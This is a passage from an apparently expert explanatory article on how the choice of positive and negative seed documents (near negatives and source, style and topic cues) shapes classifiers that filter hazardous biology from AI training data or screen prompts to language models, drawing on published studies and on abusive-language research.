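The cybersecurity corpus has about 1,000 documents, under 1% of the negatives, and the classifier can also use the biology on a page that mixes it with hacking. O'Brien and colleagues report no comparison of classifiers trained with and without the corpus. But anyone reusing the seed set to build a filter for several kinds of hazard, including hacking, would first have to remove the hacking passages from the negatives, because their label would train the filter to let them through.

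### How the negatives prune a keyword list

The choice of negatives also shaped the keyword list. Llama took candidate terms from the 15,231 forget papers in the training set, then judged whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The negatives affected only the last step, which required positives to account for at least 40% of a term's occurrences.

A term that appears in 10% of the positives (1,523 papers) and 3% of the 59,041 ready-made negatives (1,771 papers) stays on the list, because positives make up 46% of the 3,294 papers that contain it. If the team had collected twice as many negatives of the same kind, the term would still appear in 10% of the positives and 3% of the negatives, but that 3% would be 3,542 papers. The positives' share would fall to 30%, and the term would be removed.

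With these numbers, the 40% rule keeps a term if it is at least 2.6 times as common among the positives as among the negatives. With twice the negatives, the term would have to be 5.2 times as common. A rule that compared the two percentages directly would give the same result in both cases. The team chose 40% by trying several values on a separate set of labelled documents, so with more negatives they might have chosen a lower value and kept the term.

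Near negatives prune much more efficiently. If the team had added just 5,000 ordinary virology papers, half of which contained the term, it would appear in 4,271 negatives and the positives' share would fall to 26%, a bigger drop than 59,041 more general papers would produce.

However, O'Brien and colleagues describe the rule in two ways. They say that positives make up at least 40% of each term's occurrences, which is the reading used here, but they also define the ratio as positives divided by negatives. Under that definition, doubling the negatives would lower the term's ratio from 0.86 to 0.43, which would keep it on the list. Removing it would take about 2.15 times the original number of negatives.

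A random sample of 100 terms from the list suggests that the pruning was light. It includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" (a condition in which a baby's head is unusually small) and "taq DNA polymerase" (a standard laboratory enzyme for copying DNA). More virology and laboratory work on viruses among the negatives might have removed some of these terms. A document must contain two terms to be flagged, which helps, but a routine vaccine paper could easily contain two.

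### Near negatives built on purpose

Developers of classifiers that screen conversations with language models have the same difficulty, since a question about poisons can come from a murderer or a crime novelist. Two companies recently published details of seed sets with many near negatives.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier from Astroware AI that checks a user's prompt before a language model answers it. The company generated its examples from a written policy with 2,940 subcategories. Of the 1,259,451 examples, 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless but close to a particular harmful subject, and 17.2% are ordinary harmless prompts. The company included the last group because a classifier can also wrongly flag everyday requests far from the boundary.

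For each harmful subcategory, a language model writes a harmless counterpart that has the same topic and as much of the same vocabulary as possible, but a different intent. The policy on arson, for example, lists words such as "accelerant" that arsonists and fire investigators share, and names fire investigation as a legitimate use that a classifier is likely to confuse with arson. If "accelerant" is equally common in the harmful and harmless texts, its *p*₊ and *p*₋ are equal, and the word no longer affects the score. Astroware also keeps each pair together in either the training or the test data, so that the classifier cannot do well on the test by recognising a topic from training.

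The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9 (out of 100) on seven public benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best competing open model. It is hard to say how much the near negatives contributed, because Astroware does not report results for a version trained without them, and HaloGuard differs from its competitors in many other ways. Astroware also made these measurements itself, and it gives the larger model's false-positive rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another.

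A mistake during development comes closer to a test. In an early version, Astroware translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, and the classifier scored the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The formula predicts this when a region of the seed set contains positives and no negatives. The company fixed it by translating the harmless counterparts as well.

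The fix only partly worked. In Astroware's multilingual test, the smaller model wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian and Nepali languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 16.2% in a mostly European group. Astroware attributes this to thin coverage and says that the two worst groups have the smallest shares of harmful examples, but its own breakdown shows a smaller share for the European group (26.7%, against 28.7% and 30.1%). According to the formula, a smaller share of harmful examples should also lower the scores, and so reduce false positives. Something else is probably responsible, such as poor translations or the underlying model's weaker command of those languages.

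The second company, Ant Group, screens both requests to AI agents (language models that can use tools and take actions) and the agents' responses. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a separate small classifier for each of seven kinds of security risk, such as malicious code or the theft of sensitive information. The team uses at most three negatives per positive, from three sources. Hard negatives are near negatives that a language model writes alongside a risky example, in similar words. Cross-domain negatives are positives for one of the other risks. Safe negatives are general harmless examples. The hard negatives may not outnumber the positives, and the other two sources split the remainder equally.

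Cross-domain negatives work much like the hacking passages in the biology classifier, but Ant Group's team first removes any example also labeled with the target risk. O'Brien and colleagues mention no such check, although few hacking guides are likely to contain hazardous biology.

The share of hard negatives varies by risk, from 11% of the negatives for malicious code to 68% for responses that give dangerous instructions. The risks differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show what effect that share has. The team ran three sets of experiments that varied parts of the system, but none varied the mix of negatives.

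Results on outside data suggest that near negatives from one source do not teach a classifier where the boundary falls in data from other sources. On Ant Group's own benchmark of requests, the largest model's fast classifiers had 94.1% precision and 98.7% recall. On examples adapted from five public benchmarks, recall was about the same but precision fell to 84.7%. The numbers of harmful and harmless examples in each set imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 5% to about 37%. Some of those errors may be debatable, because the team picked public examples that contained a recognisable risk, so the ones its panel of models later labelled harmless are probably close calls.

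### Whether near negatives protect text that should go

Every near negative lowers the score of texts that resemble it, and some of those texts may be hazardous. In the worked example, where virology makes up 20% of the negatives, suppose one in ten of those virology papers is hazardous. Hazardous papers then score 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.02) = 0.94 and ordinary virology scores 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.18) = 0.80, so a threshold of 0.9 still separates them. But if half of the virology papers are hazardous, hazardous papers score 0.75 and ordinary ones 0.88, and any threshold low enough to remove the hazardous papers would also remove the ordinary ones.

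The order reverses when the share of hazardous papers is higher among the near negatives than among the positives, where it is 30% here. If only 5% of the positives were hazardous, any share above 5% among the near negatives would reverse it. A builder who chose positives loosely therefore needs to be more careful with near negatives. Li and colleagues describe no check on how many of their forget papers are dangerous, so anyone who adds virology papers to their retain corpus doesn't know how many of those can be hazardous before the order reverses.

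Developers usually check the near negatives. Astroware rejects or rewrites any example meant to be harmless that gives practical instructions, because it would teach the classifier that unsafe content is safe. It also warns against examples that are too general, which do not help set the boundary. Ant Group's team has a second model label every example and discards those on which the two models disagree. This removes many mislabelled examples, but it probably also removes the examples closest to the boundary, which would have been the most informative.

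For a biology filter, the builder could leave doubtful papers out of both seed sets and keep as negatives only those that clearly offer no help, such as outbreak histories and reports on how well a vaccine protected people. The keyword exclusion in the retain corpus left out whole topics instead. Checking each paper would be slower, but at half an hour a paper, an expert could read 2,000 virology papers in about six months.

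Some people would object to including virology papers among the negatives even if each paper were harmless on its own. Li and colleagues wanted models to lose expert-level knowledge of virology because it is a step toward the most dangerous knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues measure their success with the exam that Li and colleagues used. On this view, a classifier that learns not to flag expert virology has failed.

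Near negatives can mark whichever boundary the builder chooses. If the builder wants to remove all expert-level virology, the near negatives should come from just beyond it, such as school textbooks on viruses, public-health advice and general laboratory methods. The unlearning experiment, in which the model lost its introductory virology, used no near negatives of this kind.

There is also some evidence that returning flagged documents to the training data need not restore the unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on data without any of the documents the keyword list had flagged. For a second model, they let the classifier return the documents it approved to the scientific mixture, which restored nearly half of the flagged documents in that mixture. The first model averaged 29.9% on the biosecurity questions and the second 30.4%, compared with 39.7% for a model trained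 on unfiltered data. Nobody has reported how many of the returned documents were about virology.

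## Cues from source and writing style

Near negatives match the positives in subject, but the two sets can still differ in source and writing style. A classifier can use these differences as spurious cues to separate the sets. A source cue is a feature that reveals where a document came from, such as a journal's name, a website's menu, traces of a file format, or boilerplate like "Received 4 March, accepted 9 June". A style cue is a feature of the writing apart from its subject, such as its register (how formal or technical it is), length or layout.

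Source and style cues become predictive when a builder takes positives from one place and negatives from another. Suppose that 90% of the positives and 3% of the negatives contain a line with a submission date, and that there are equal numbers of each. For a classifier that used only this cue, the ideal score for a text with such a line would be 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.03) = 0.97. This happens unintentionally, because collections of worrying documents and collections of ordinary ones tend to have different publishers, file formats and clean-up software. A date line is also easier to learn than hazardous knowledge because it looks much the same in every paper, while hazardous knowledge looks different in each one.

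### Text-quality filters as a precedent

Developers ran into this problem when selecting well-written text from the web. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, OpenAI used a quality filter, a classifier that scores how closely a document resembles text the developers consider good. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. The positive examples were books, Wikipedia articles and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The negative examples were a random sample of Common Crawl, a large web archive. Nobody read the documents for quality, so the labels were based only on where each text came from. The rebuilt filter reached an F1 of 90.4% on held-out text from the same sources.

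Gururangan and colleagues ran a text-quality classifier on about 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, after controlling for topic, scores were 9 percentage points higher for each doubling of an article's length and 5 points lower for articles that used "I", "we" or "you". Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but these effects were modest. Scores were one point higher for each doubling of local house prices, and the school and neighbourhood factors together accounted for about 14% of the variation between schools.

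The scores had little to do with other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in scores between articles from factually reliable news outlets and articles from unreliable ones. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the filter's scores were only weakly correlated with the examiners' marks (0.12). The essay question mattered far more, with essays about advertising scoring much higher than essays about travelling in a group, a question that tends to draw out personal stories. The filter also scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction.

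The F1 of 90.4% therefore measured how well the filter recognised its sources. Gururangan and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Gao, which found that aggressive filtering with the GPT-3 method made language models worse at later tasks. Quality filters are still in use. O'Brien and colleagues applied their hazard filter to DCLM, a web corpus whose pages had already been selected partly with a quality filter.

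### Where the negatives come from

A builder whose positives are PubMed papers could also take the negatives from PubMed, as Li and colleagues did for their biology retain corpus. Many unlearning studies, including Li and colleagues' own experiments, instead contrast PubMed papers with Wikipedia articles. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with an unlearning method that used PubMed papers as forget text and free e-books from Project Gutenberg as retain text.

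Suppose someone trains a hazard classifier on PubMed positives and Wikipedia negatives. Wikipedia has many articles about viruses and diseases, so a classifier that relied on subject would wrongly flag some of the negatives. One that relied on the form of a journal paper, with its abstract, methods section and numbered references, would make no mistakes, so training favours this approach. Wikipedia's articles on viruses should serve as near negatives, but here they push the classifier towards the source cue.

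The table gives the likely results for a classifier that uses every cue in its seeds, assuming its labels are otherwise accurate and the PubMed negatives cover ordinary medicine.

| Text | PubMed negatives | Wikipedia negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous journal paper | Removed | Removed |
| Journal paper on knee surgery | Kept | Removed |
| Encyclopedia article with the hazardous paper's details | Depends on the wording | Kept |
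| Forum post or lecture with the same details | Depends on the wording | Probably kept |

A classifier trained with Wikipedia articles as its negative examples removes harmless papers because they look like papers, and it lets through hazardous knowledge that appears in a forum post or a lecture instead of a paper.

When the negatives are PubMed papers, the classifier can't separate them from the positives just by recognising a paper, since the positives are papers too. Journal names can still predict the label if the text includes them, because the positives probably come disproportionately from virology journals. Training only on papers also gives the classifier no examples of hazardous knowledge from outside journals. What it learns may carry over to a lecture, which uses many of the same technical terms, but a forum post in everyday language might use almost none of them.

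The same shortcut can occur in unlearning. If the forget text is all journal papers and the retain text is all encyclopedia articles, a model can satisfy the training procedure by failing only on text that looks like a journal paper. The exam questions do not look like papers, so the model could still answer them correctly.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report difficulty making a model unlearn with Li and colleagues' corpora and public texts such as Wikipedia articles, especially in biology and with methods other than the one Li and colleagues had introduced. They suspect that the datasets differ in so many ways that the methods could reach a low training loss by distinguishing them, with little effect on exam scores. They did not test this hypothesis, and they do not single out format.

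To give the forget and retain text a common form, they had Gemini Flash, a Google model, write questions and answers from the forget corpora, the retain corpora and Wikipedia. After trying several combinations, they settled on question-and-answer pairs for all of the forget text, and an even mixture of such pairs and ordinary Wikipedia prose for the retain text. A classifier could therefore still identify prose as retain text by its form. If the two sides were equal in size, the ideal score for a text judged only by its question-and-answer form would be 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

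This remedy would be hard to apply to a filter, which has to classify documents in whatever form they come. A builder who turned all the seeds into questions and answers would also have to convert the documents to be filtered. In O'Brien and colleagues' main corpus, that would mean running a language model over the roughly 34.5 million documents that the keyword list flagged.

### Rewriting papers as lectures, exams and articles

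O'Brien and colleagues started with PubMed papers for both their positive and negative examples, except for the negatives on other subjects. They worried most about the second error. The web pages that Llama had labelled added real examples of other kinds of writing, and the team also had a Llama model rewrite the papers.

The model rewrote each positive paper, and a sample of the general biology papers, as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. Its instructions were to write as a professor. The article had to be engaging but at graduate level, and keep all the technical terms, numbers and statistical findings. The lecture had to keep them too, in a conversational tone with rhetorical questions, emphasis marks and hints that the slide was changing. The exam had to consist of multiple-choice questions on technical knowledge that a reader would be unlikely to find elsewhere. Each rewritten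 document kept its source paper's label.

O'Brien and colleagues name Llama 3.1 8B as the model in one appendix and Llama 3.3 70B in another. When they account for the computation that went into the filter, they mention only the larger model, and attribute about half of the total to its generation of synthetic data.

The team rewrote all the positives but only some of the negatives. If each sampled negative also produced three versions, the sample was about 6,200 documents, roughly a tenth of the original negatives in the training set. The training set therefore breaks down as follows:

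| Kind of training document | Positives | Negatives | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals (papers and other ready-made texts) | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Rewritten by a model | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
| Web pages labelled by a model | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |

Of the 64,376 rewritten documents, 71% are positive, compared with 21% of the originals, so signs that a model rewrote a document predict its label. The positive and negative documents differed little in form until the rewriting introduced this difference. O'Brien and colleagues publish the counts but not these percentages, and they do not test whether the classifier used the cue. The original negatives include texts on subjects other than biology, so the share of positives among the original biology papers alone is higher than 21%. It would be 24% if 10,000 of the originals were on other subjects.

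Rewritten text is probably easy to recognise. The model was instructed to begin every rewrite with a fixed tag, the word "transformed" in capitals and brackets. A careful builder would delete the tag before training, but O'Brien and colleagues don't mention doing so in their description of the rewriting. If the tag stayed in, the classifier could have used it to identify rewritten text perfectly. Even without the tag, the rhetorical questions and slide cues remain. The instructions for articles also forbid closing remarks that offer to transform more texts, which suggests that the model had been adding them. The published versions of the other two sets of instructions don't include this ban.

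Astroware's translation mistake was a more extreme case of the same imbalance, leaving some languages with harmful examples and no harmless ones. Builders can balance the two more easily if they have a model generate both kinds of example from written rules, though this creates other problems.

### How much the rewriting cue could matter

The odds that a training document is positive are 2.47 to 1 for the rewritten documents (45,801 ÷ 18,575) and 0.12 to 1 for the web pages, a ratio of about 20. If style and content are independent within each pile, which is a simplification, the same content has about 20 times higher odds of being positive in the style of a rewritten lecture than in the style of a web page. Content that would score 0.002 on a web page would score about 0.04 in a lecture. The threshold was 0.0105, so the filter would keep the web page and remove the lecture.

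The cue would change the filter's decision only for documents near the threshold. The filter would remove a text with strong evidence of virology whatever its style, and keep one with almost no evidence. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model whose filter used a threshold of 0.5. That filter would remove a text whose only cue was a rewritten style, because the text would score 0.71.

The harmless documents at risk of removal would be real lectures, exam questions and perhaps pages that language models wrote. The scientific mixture contains many of them. About 28.6 million of its 89 million documents come from Flan, a collection of instructions and answers that includes multiple-choice questions in many formats. A harmless question about antibodies resembles the rewritten exams more than anything else in the seed set, and the filter could remove it if it contained two terms from the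 keyword list. The rewriting was meant to help the classifier recognise hazardous lectures and exams, but it may have done so partly by making the classifier more likely to flag lectures and exams in general.

The 11% positive rate among the web pages is less of a problem than the 71% rate among the rewritten documents. The classifier has to judge web pages of the same kind, so if Llama's labels are about right, 11% is close to the real share of positives among them, and a classifier that uses the source to give them a low starting score is relying on legitimate evidence. The 71% reflects only how many papers on each side the team chose to rewrite and doesn't correspond to anything in the target corpus.

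The team kept all versions of a paper in the same split, so the classifier could not do well on the test documents by remembering a paper's content from training. But using the style cue would still have raised its test score, because the test set has a weaker form of the same imbalance. About 58% of the rewritten documents in the test set are positive, compared with 25% of the originals and 13% of the web pages.

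The team could have balanced the rewritten documents with little extra generation by rewriting every original once, in one of the three forms chosen at random. The model would have produced 74,272 documents instead of 64,376, and 21% of them would have been positive, the same share as in the originals. The rewritten style would then not have helped the classifier tell positive papers from negative ones, though it would have seen each positive in one new form rather than three. Alternatively, the team could have given each rewritten negative nearly ten times the weight in training, which needs no new text but gives those roughly 6,200 papers a great deal of influence.

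Even a balanced set would leave a gap, because all three forms keep the language of experts and none would produce anything like the invented newspaper report on the foiled plot. The only positives that might resemble that report are the 6,485 web pages, about a tenth of the total, all of which contained at least two terms from the keyword list.

The documents the filter removed give some hints about which cues the classifier used. In the scientific mixture, the vast majority of them came from Semantic Scholar, the collection of academic papers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most of the seeds were scientific documents, and that papers are a natural place to find the knowledge they wanted to remove. They print two removed papers, chosen at random. One reviews whether infections cause Crohn's disease, and the other studies small RNA molecules in the blood of hepatitis B patients. Both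 look harmless, as would be expected if the classifier flagged papers because of their source, but both are also about infection, so their subject could explain their removal just as well.

The classifier also made errors on text unlike the seeds. O'Brien and colleagues think most of the removals from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were probably mistakes. One was a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. In Flan, the filter removed a translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring, and they suspect that translation exercises cause false positives because the classifier was trained only on English. They describe only removed documents, so their samples can't be used to judge whether the filter missed hazardous text written in an unfamiliar style.

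### Linear probes as a guard

Another approach is to leave the seeds as they are and limit what the classifier can learn from them. Rathi and Radford did this by training only a final layer on top of a fixed network, an arrangement known as a linear probe. If the network turns a token into a list of numbers **h**, the probe learns a weight for each number, adds up the weighted numbers and a constant, and converts the total into a score:

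*s* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + *b*))

For a network the size of ModernBERT-Large, the probe has about a thousand trainable parameters, while the full fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues used adjusts 395 million.

Rathi and Radford chose probes for their robustness to spurious correlations, which mattered more because their labels were somewhat noisy. Their classifier comparisons vary the underlying network and its training text but always use a probe, so the results do not show how much the probes themselves helped.

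A probe may be less prone than full fine-tuning to learning source cues. Fine-tuning can reshape the whole network around whatever separates the positive and negative documents, such as the look of a journal paper, whereas a probe can use only features the network learned in pretraining. However, those features almost certainly include style, because a network that learns by guessing hidden words does better if it can tell a journal paper from a chat, where different words are likely. A probe trained on PubMed positives and Wikipedia negatives would therefore have a strong source cue available.

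The GPT-3 quality filter shows that a simple classifier can pick up cues from source and writing style. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter as a linear model, like a probe, with a weight for each word or short phrase. Its scores rose with document length and fell with the use of "I" and "you". The model had no pretrained network underneath, so it is not a direct test of probes, but it was far less flexible than a fully fine-tuned network.

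Rathi and Radford's seed documents probably protect against source and style cues at least as much as their probes do. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They drew about three quarters of their 128,000 documents in equal parts from seven academic and literary sources, including PubMed, the physics and mathematics server arXiv and Project Gutenberg, and the rest from educational web pages. They also labelled individual tokens. A passage in a PubMed paper counted as negative if their labelling procedure did not recognise it as medical, so a paper's source could not determine the label of every token in it. Project Gutenberg gives weaker protection, since nearly everything in a novel is negative.

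The final token classifier had an F1 of 0.856 on held-out text with the same mixture of sources as its training data, and 0.894 on a test set made up entirely of educational web pages. A version that scored whole documents had 0.922 and 0.941 on the same two tests. These results are encouraging, because a classifier that mainly recognised journal papers should have done worse on the web pages. But about a quarter of the training documents came from the same web collection, so the test measured how well the classifier coped with a change in the mixture. Only a test on a source absent from its training data would show whether it could do without source cues.

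## Cues from the mix of topics

A topic cue is a subject more common among the positives than the negatives, so a text's subject predicts its label. Taking all the seeds from one place removes source cues but can leave topic cues. In the running case, the positive and negative biology papers all came from PubMed, but Li and colleagues had excluded the exam's topics from the negatives.

Two invented seed sets show how a topic cue differs from a source cue. Both use journal papers on bird flu as positives. One builder takes journal papers on knee surgery as negatives, so the two piles look alike and the classifier learns to recognise the subject. Another builder takes newspaper reports on bird flu, so the subjects match and the classifier learns to recognise journal papers. The two classifiers then meet four harmless documents:

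| | Journal paper | News report |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu | Both classifiers flag it | Only the classifier with the topic cue flags it |
| Knee surgery | Only the classifier with the source cue flags it | Neither flags it |

### When a subject can stand in for hazard

A text's subject is real evidence, since a virology paper is more likely to be dangerous than a paper on knee surgery. The trouble starts when the seeds exaggerate that evidence. If a classifier judged by subject alone, the earlier formula for the ideal score of a text on subject *t*, written as odds, would become

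odds(*t*) = π ÷ (1 − π) × *p*₊(*t*) ÷ *p*₋(*t*)

with π, *p*₊ and *p*₋ as before. The last ratio measures how strongly the subject counts towards hazard. Suppose one virus accounts for 30% of the positives and 1% of the negatives, which multiplies the odds by 30. In the target corpus, it accounts for 30% of the hazardous documents but also for 6% of the harmless ones, because newspapers wrote about it for years. The right factor there is 5, so the classifier overstates the odds sixfold. Moving the threshold cannot correct this, because the error affects only one subject and the new threshold would be wrong for all the others.

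A document's subject is a reasonable proxy for hazard when this ratio is about the same in the seeds and the target corpus. Even then, a classifier that relies on subject works well only if nearly everything written on that subject is hazardous, or if the builder wants to remove the whole subject anyway.

A pandemic distorts the ratio of positives to negatives about a virus. Scientists write many papers about the virus in a few years, and these can make up a large share of the positives. Harmless writing about it also spreads into sports pages and financial news, which the negatives may not cover.

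### COVID-19 in the biology filter

O'Brien and colleagues do not break down their positives by subject, so the share about COVID-19 has to be inferred. The exam behind the forget corpus includes questions about SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Of the 100 randomly chosen keywords they print, five name a coronavirus or a group of coronaviruses. That suggests about 300 such terms in the full list, though with so small a sample the number could plausibly be anywhere from 100 to 700. Coronaviruses are well represented, but the sample cannot show that they dominate, because herpesviruses turn up about as often and the list contains each term only once, however many papers use it.

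The team anticipated part of the problem. Their instructions for extracting keywords told Llama to skip words that the pandemic had made common, such as "lockdown" and "coronavirus", though the plural "coronaviruses" still appears in the printed sample. But their instructions for labelling web pages told Llama to label borderline text as hazardous, and to "be inclined" to do the same for technical text related to COVID. O'Brien and colleagues do not explain this, but the reason may be that the exam covers the virus.

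The table gives their verdict on the documents that the two-stage filter removed from each source in the scientific mixture, with the two examples they print:

| Source | Their reading of the removed documents | The two printed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scholar (academic papers) | Commonly biomedical, public-health and virology papers | Infections and Crohn's disease; hepatitis B |
| DCLM (web pages) | Scientific papers are often likely hits; discussion of COVID-19 is a common source of false positives | Transplant rejection in mice; a news item on oil prices |
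| Wikipedia | Likely hits include pages on dead people, drugs and antibiotic resistance; likely mistakes are often non-technical pages that discuss pandemics | The basketball tournament; combined antibiotics |
| StackExchange (questions and answers) | Mostly likely false positives | A problem in single-cell genetics; protecting software |
| Flan (instructions and answers) | One obvious mistake; translation tasks may cause others | Drought monitoring; an article on the deadliest viruses |
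| Camel (a small set of science text) | Mostly biology related to the target | Proteins in prostate cancer; improving an antibiotic |

Some of these interpretations are generous. O'Brien and colleagues do not explain why pages on dead people would contain the knowledge they wanted to remove, and neither Camel example is obviously connected to the exam's topics. The table also shows that COVID-19 accounts for only part of the errors. Two of the twelve printed documents mention it, and five have nothing to do with infection.

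The basketball page is the oddest removal. As printed, it mentions the disease once, in a sentence about the cancellation, and contains no other biology. Yet it must have matched two terms on the keyword list to reach the classifier. Either "COVID-19" and "pandemic" were both on the list despite the instructions, or some short term matched an ordinary word. O'Brien and colleagues do not report which terms matched.

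The classifier's threshold is so low that, if it judged COVID pages by subject alone, one hazardous label per 95 COVID seeds would remove them all. The actual share was very likely at least that high, because Llama gave the label to about 11% of all flagged web pages and was told to lean towards it on technical COVID text. A real classifier can also detect how technical a page is, which should have saved the oil-price story, but a threshold this low removes any page that scores as even slightly likely to be hazardous. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed 2.02% of the scientific mixture, less than half as much as at the lower threshold. The team does not say whether either COVID page would have survived at 0.5.

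The removals, the instructions and the team's verdict on COVID false positives are documented, but the claim that the seeds caused the removals is an inference. The number of COVID pages the classifier saw could also explain them. The corpus includes web text from the pandemic years (the oil-price story dates from the Omicron wave), and the keyword list probably sent many COVID pages to the classifier. Those pages would then be common among the mistakes even if the classifier treated them no worse than other pages. Comparing the share of harmless COVID pages that the filter removed with the share for other flagged subjects would help decide between the explanations, but O'Brien and colleagues report no rates by subject. No one has retrained the classifier with a different proportion of COVID seeds either.

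### Abusive language as a precedent

Researchers who build classifiers for abusive posts ran into topic cues earlier and have experimented with them. Abuse is also rare, at somewhere between 0.1% and 3% of tweets. A random sample contains very little of it, so many builders search for words or events that attract abuse.

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six datasets made in different ways. For one of them, Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for terms common in hateful posts and collected many sexist tweets about women as football commentators. The words most strongly associated with abuse in this dataset included "commentator", "football" and "announcer", and few of the top ten were themselves abusive. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier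 flagged 70% as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were.

The classifier's test score on its own dataset did not reveal this. Its macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the abusive and harmless classes, was 80.5. It fell to 74.7 when Wiegand and colleagues deleted 25 topic words, such as "football", from the data.

They also tested a classifier trained on each dataset on the other five. The last column averages their results:

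| Dataset | How its builders chose posts | F1 on the same dataset | Mean F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Random sample with extra abuse | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Founta | Random sample with extra abuse | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi | Random sample with extra abuse | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Warner | By topic or keyword | 71.8 | 54.9 |
| Waseem | By topic or keyword | 80.5 | 58.4 |
| Kumar | By topic or keyword | 70.4 | 62.6 |

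Classifiers trained on one of the random-based datasets and tested on another averaged 77, compared with 58 among the three topic-based ones. Wiegand and colleagues conclude that most of the bias comes from how builders sample posts. The table is weaker evidence for this than the football test. Every classifier scored lower on new data, and the Kumar classifier, trained on posts from hand-picked Facebook pages, dropped the least. The datasets also differ in platform, in how they define abuse and in who wrote the posts. In Waseem and Hovy's, 99% of the racist tweets came from one account, which is a source cue. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) puts the usual drop on an unfamiliar dataset at 20 to 40 points, so losses of about this size are normal.

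To remove the differences between platforms, Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, drew random and topic-based samples from the same collection of posts. On Wikipedia discussions, F1 for the abusive class was 65.6 with random samples and 52.0 with topic-based ones. On a larger set of comments from another platform, the scores were 33.7 and 28.9, respectively. They conclude that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method. But they tested each classifier on posts chosen in the same way as its training posts, so the comparison shows which posts are harder to classify. It could not detect reliance on a topic cue, which lowers scores on posts chosen in some other way.

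Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, came closer to isolating the effect by changing the mix of topics while keeping the numbers of abusive and harmless examples fixed. They sorted about 160,000 comments by Wikipedia editors into 20 topics, using a program that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. Eleven topics, covering 54% of the comments, were about Wikipedia itself, including editing and copyright. A classifier trained only on these topics wrongly flagged many more ordinary tweets than classifiers trained on the other topics, because ordinary tweets did not resemble the harmless comments in its training data.

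Removing the harmless comments on these eleven topics from the full training set raised macro-averaged F1 slightly on Twitter data, from 0.89 to 0.91, and left it at 0.89 on Wikipedia. Removing harmless examples would make any classifier more likely to flag text, which explains some of the extra abuse this one caught, but its accuracy on harmless tweets also rose, from 96% to 97%.

One study found evidence against this. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) split a hate-speech dataset so that a language model's representations of the test posts differed from those of the training posts, and performance fell. The targeted groups differed between the two sets, but this did not explain the drop. However, splitting one dataset changes the data less than moving to a new platform does, and the hateful posts had fairly similar topics in both sets.

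### Subjects that the positives leave out

Topic cues also cause the opposite error, because a subject that appears only among the negatives has an ideal score of 0, however dangerous some documents on it may be. If nearly all the positives are about viruses, the classifier might let through a hazardous document about a toxin, particularly if the negatives include a lot of ordinary chemistry. This error is harder to notice than the removal of a basketball page, because someone has to search the documents that the filter kept to find it.

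The classifier that Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained on the full Wikipedia set caught 94% of generally abusive tweets but only 35% of the racist tweets and 26% of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's data. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko point out that none of the coherent topics in the Wikipedia comments was strongly associated with racism or sexism. The datasets also define abuse differently, which must account for some of the gap.

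*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides broader evidence from 240,000 annotated tweets, drawn at random from a single day for eight languages and four countries. Existing hate-speech classifiers had a mean average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, of 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on academic datasets. Much of that drop would be expected because only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, but the classifiers also missed some kinds of hatred more than others. Political hatred was more common in the day's tweets than in academic datasets for two thirds of the 12 languages and countries, and it was over-represented among the tweets that the best classifiers missed in 10 of the 12. Religious hatred, which academic datasets cover more heavily, was under-represented among the misses, also in 10 of the 12.

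Tonneau and colleagues then compared the mix of targeted groups in the academic datasets with the mix in the day's tweets. The closer the match for a language or country, the better the best classifier performed (a correlation of 0.76). Performance was not significantly related to the number of labelled posts available. The correlation is based on twelve cases, and prevalence may explain part of it, because average precision tends to rise when hateful posts are more common. India had the best result and also the highest share of hateful tweets, at 1.7%. Still, the finding agrees with that of Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, who tripled the size of their training set without changing the mix and saw no improvement.

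### Choosing the mix

A builder who knows which subjects are out of proportion can set quotas, add matching negatives or change the weight of existing seeds.

The strictest quota makes every subject equally common under every label. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues did this for hate speech in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025). They combined groups of people with insults, threats and other expressions so that each pairing occurred equally often, and had language models write about 364,000 posts with these pairings. They then trained a model to find threats in text and scored it with a version of F1. Trained on real posts, it scored 73.8 on real posts and 56.6 on balanced ones. Trained on a balanced sample of similar size, it scored 73.0 on real posts and 76.1 on balanced ones. Balanced training therefore barely lowered the score on real posts, and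 the model no longer depended on which threats usually go with which group.

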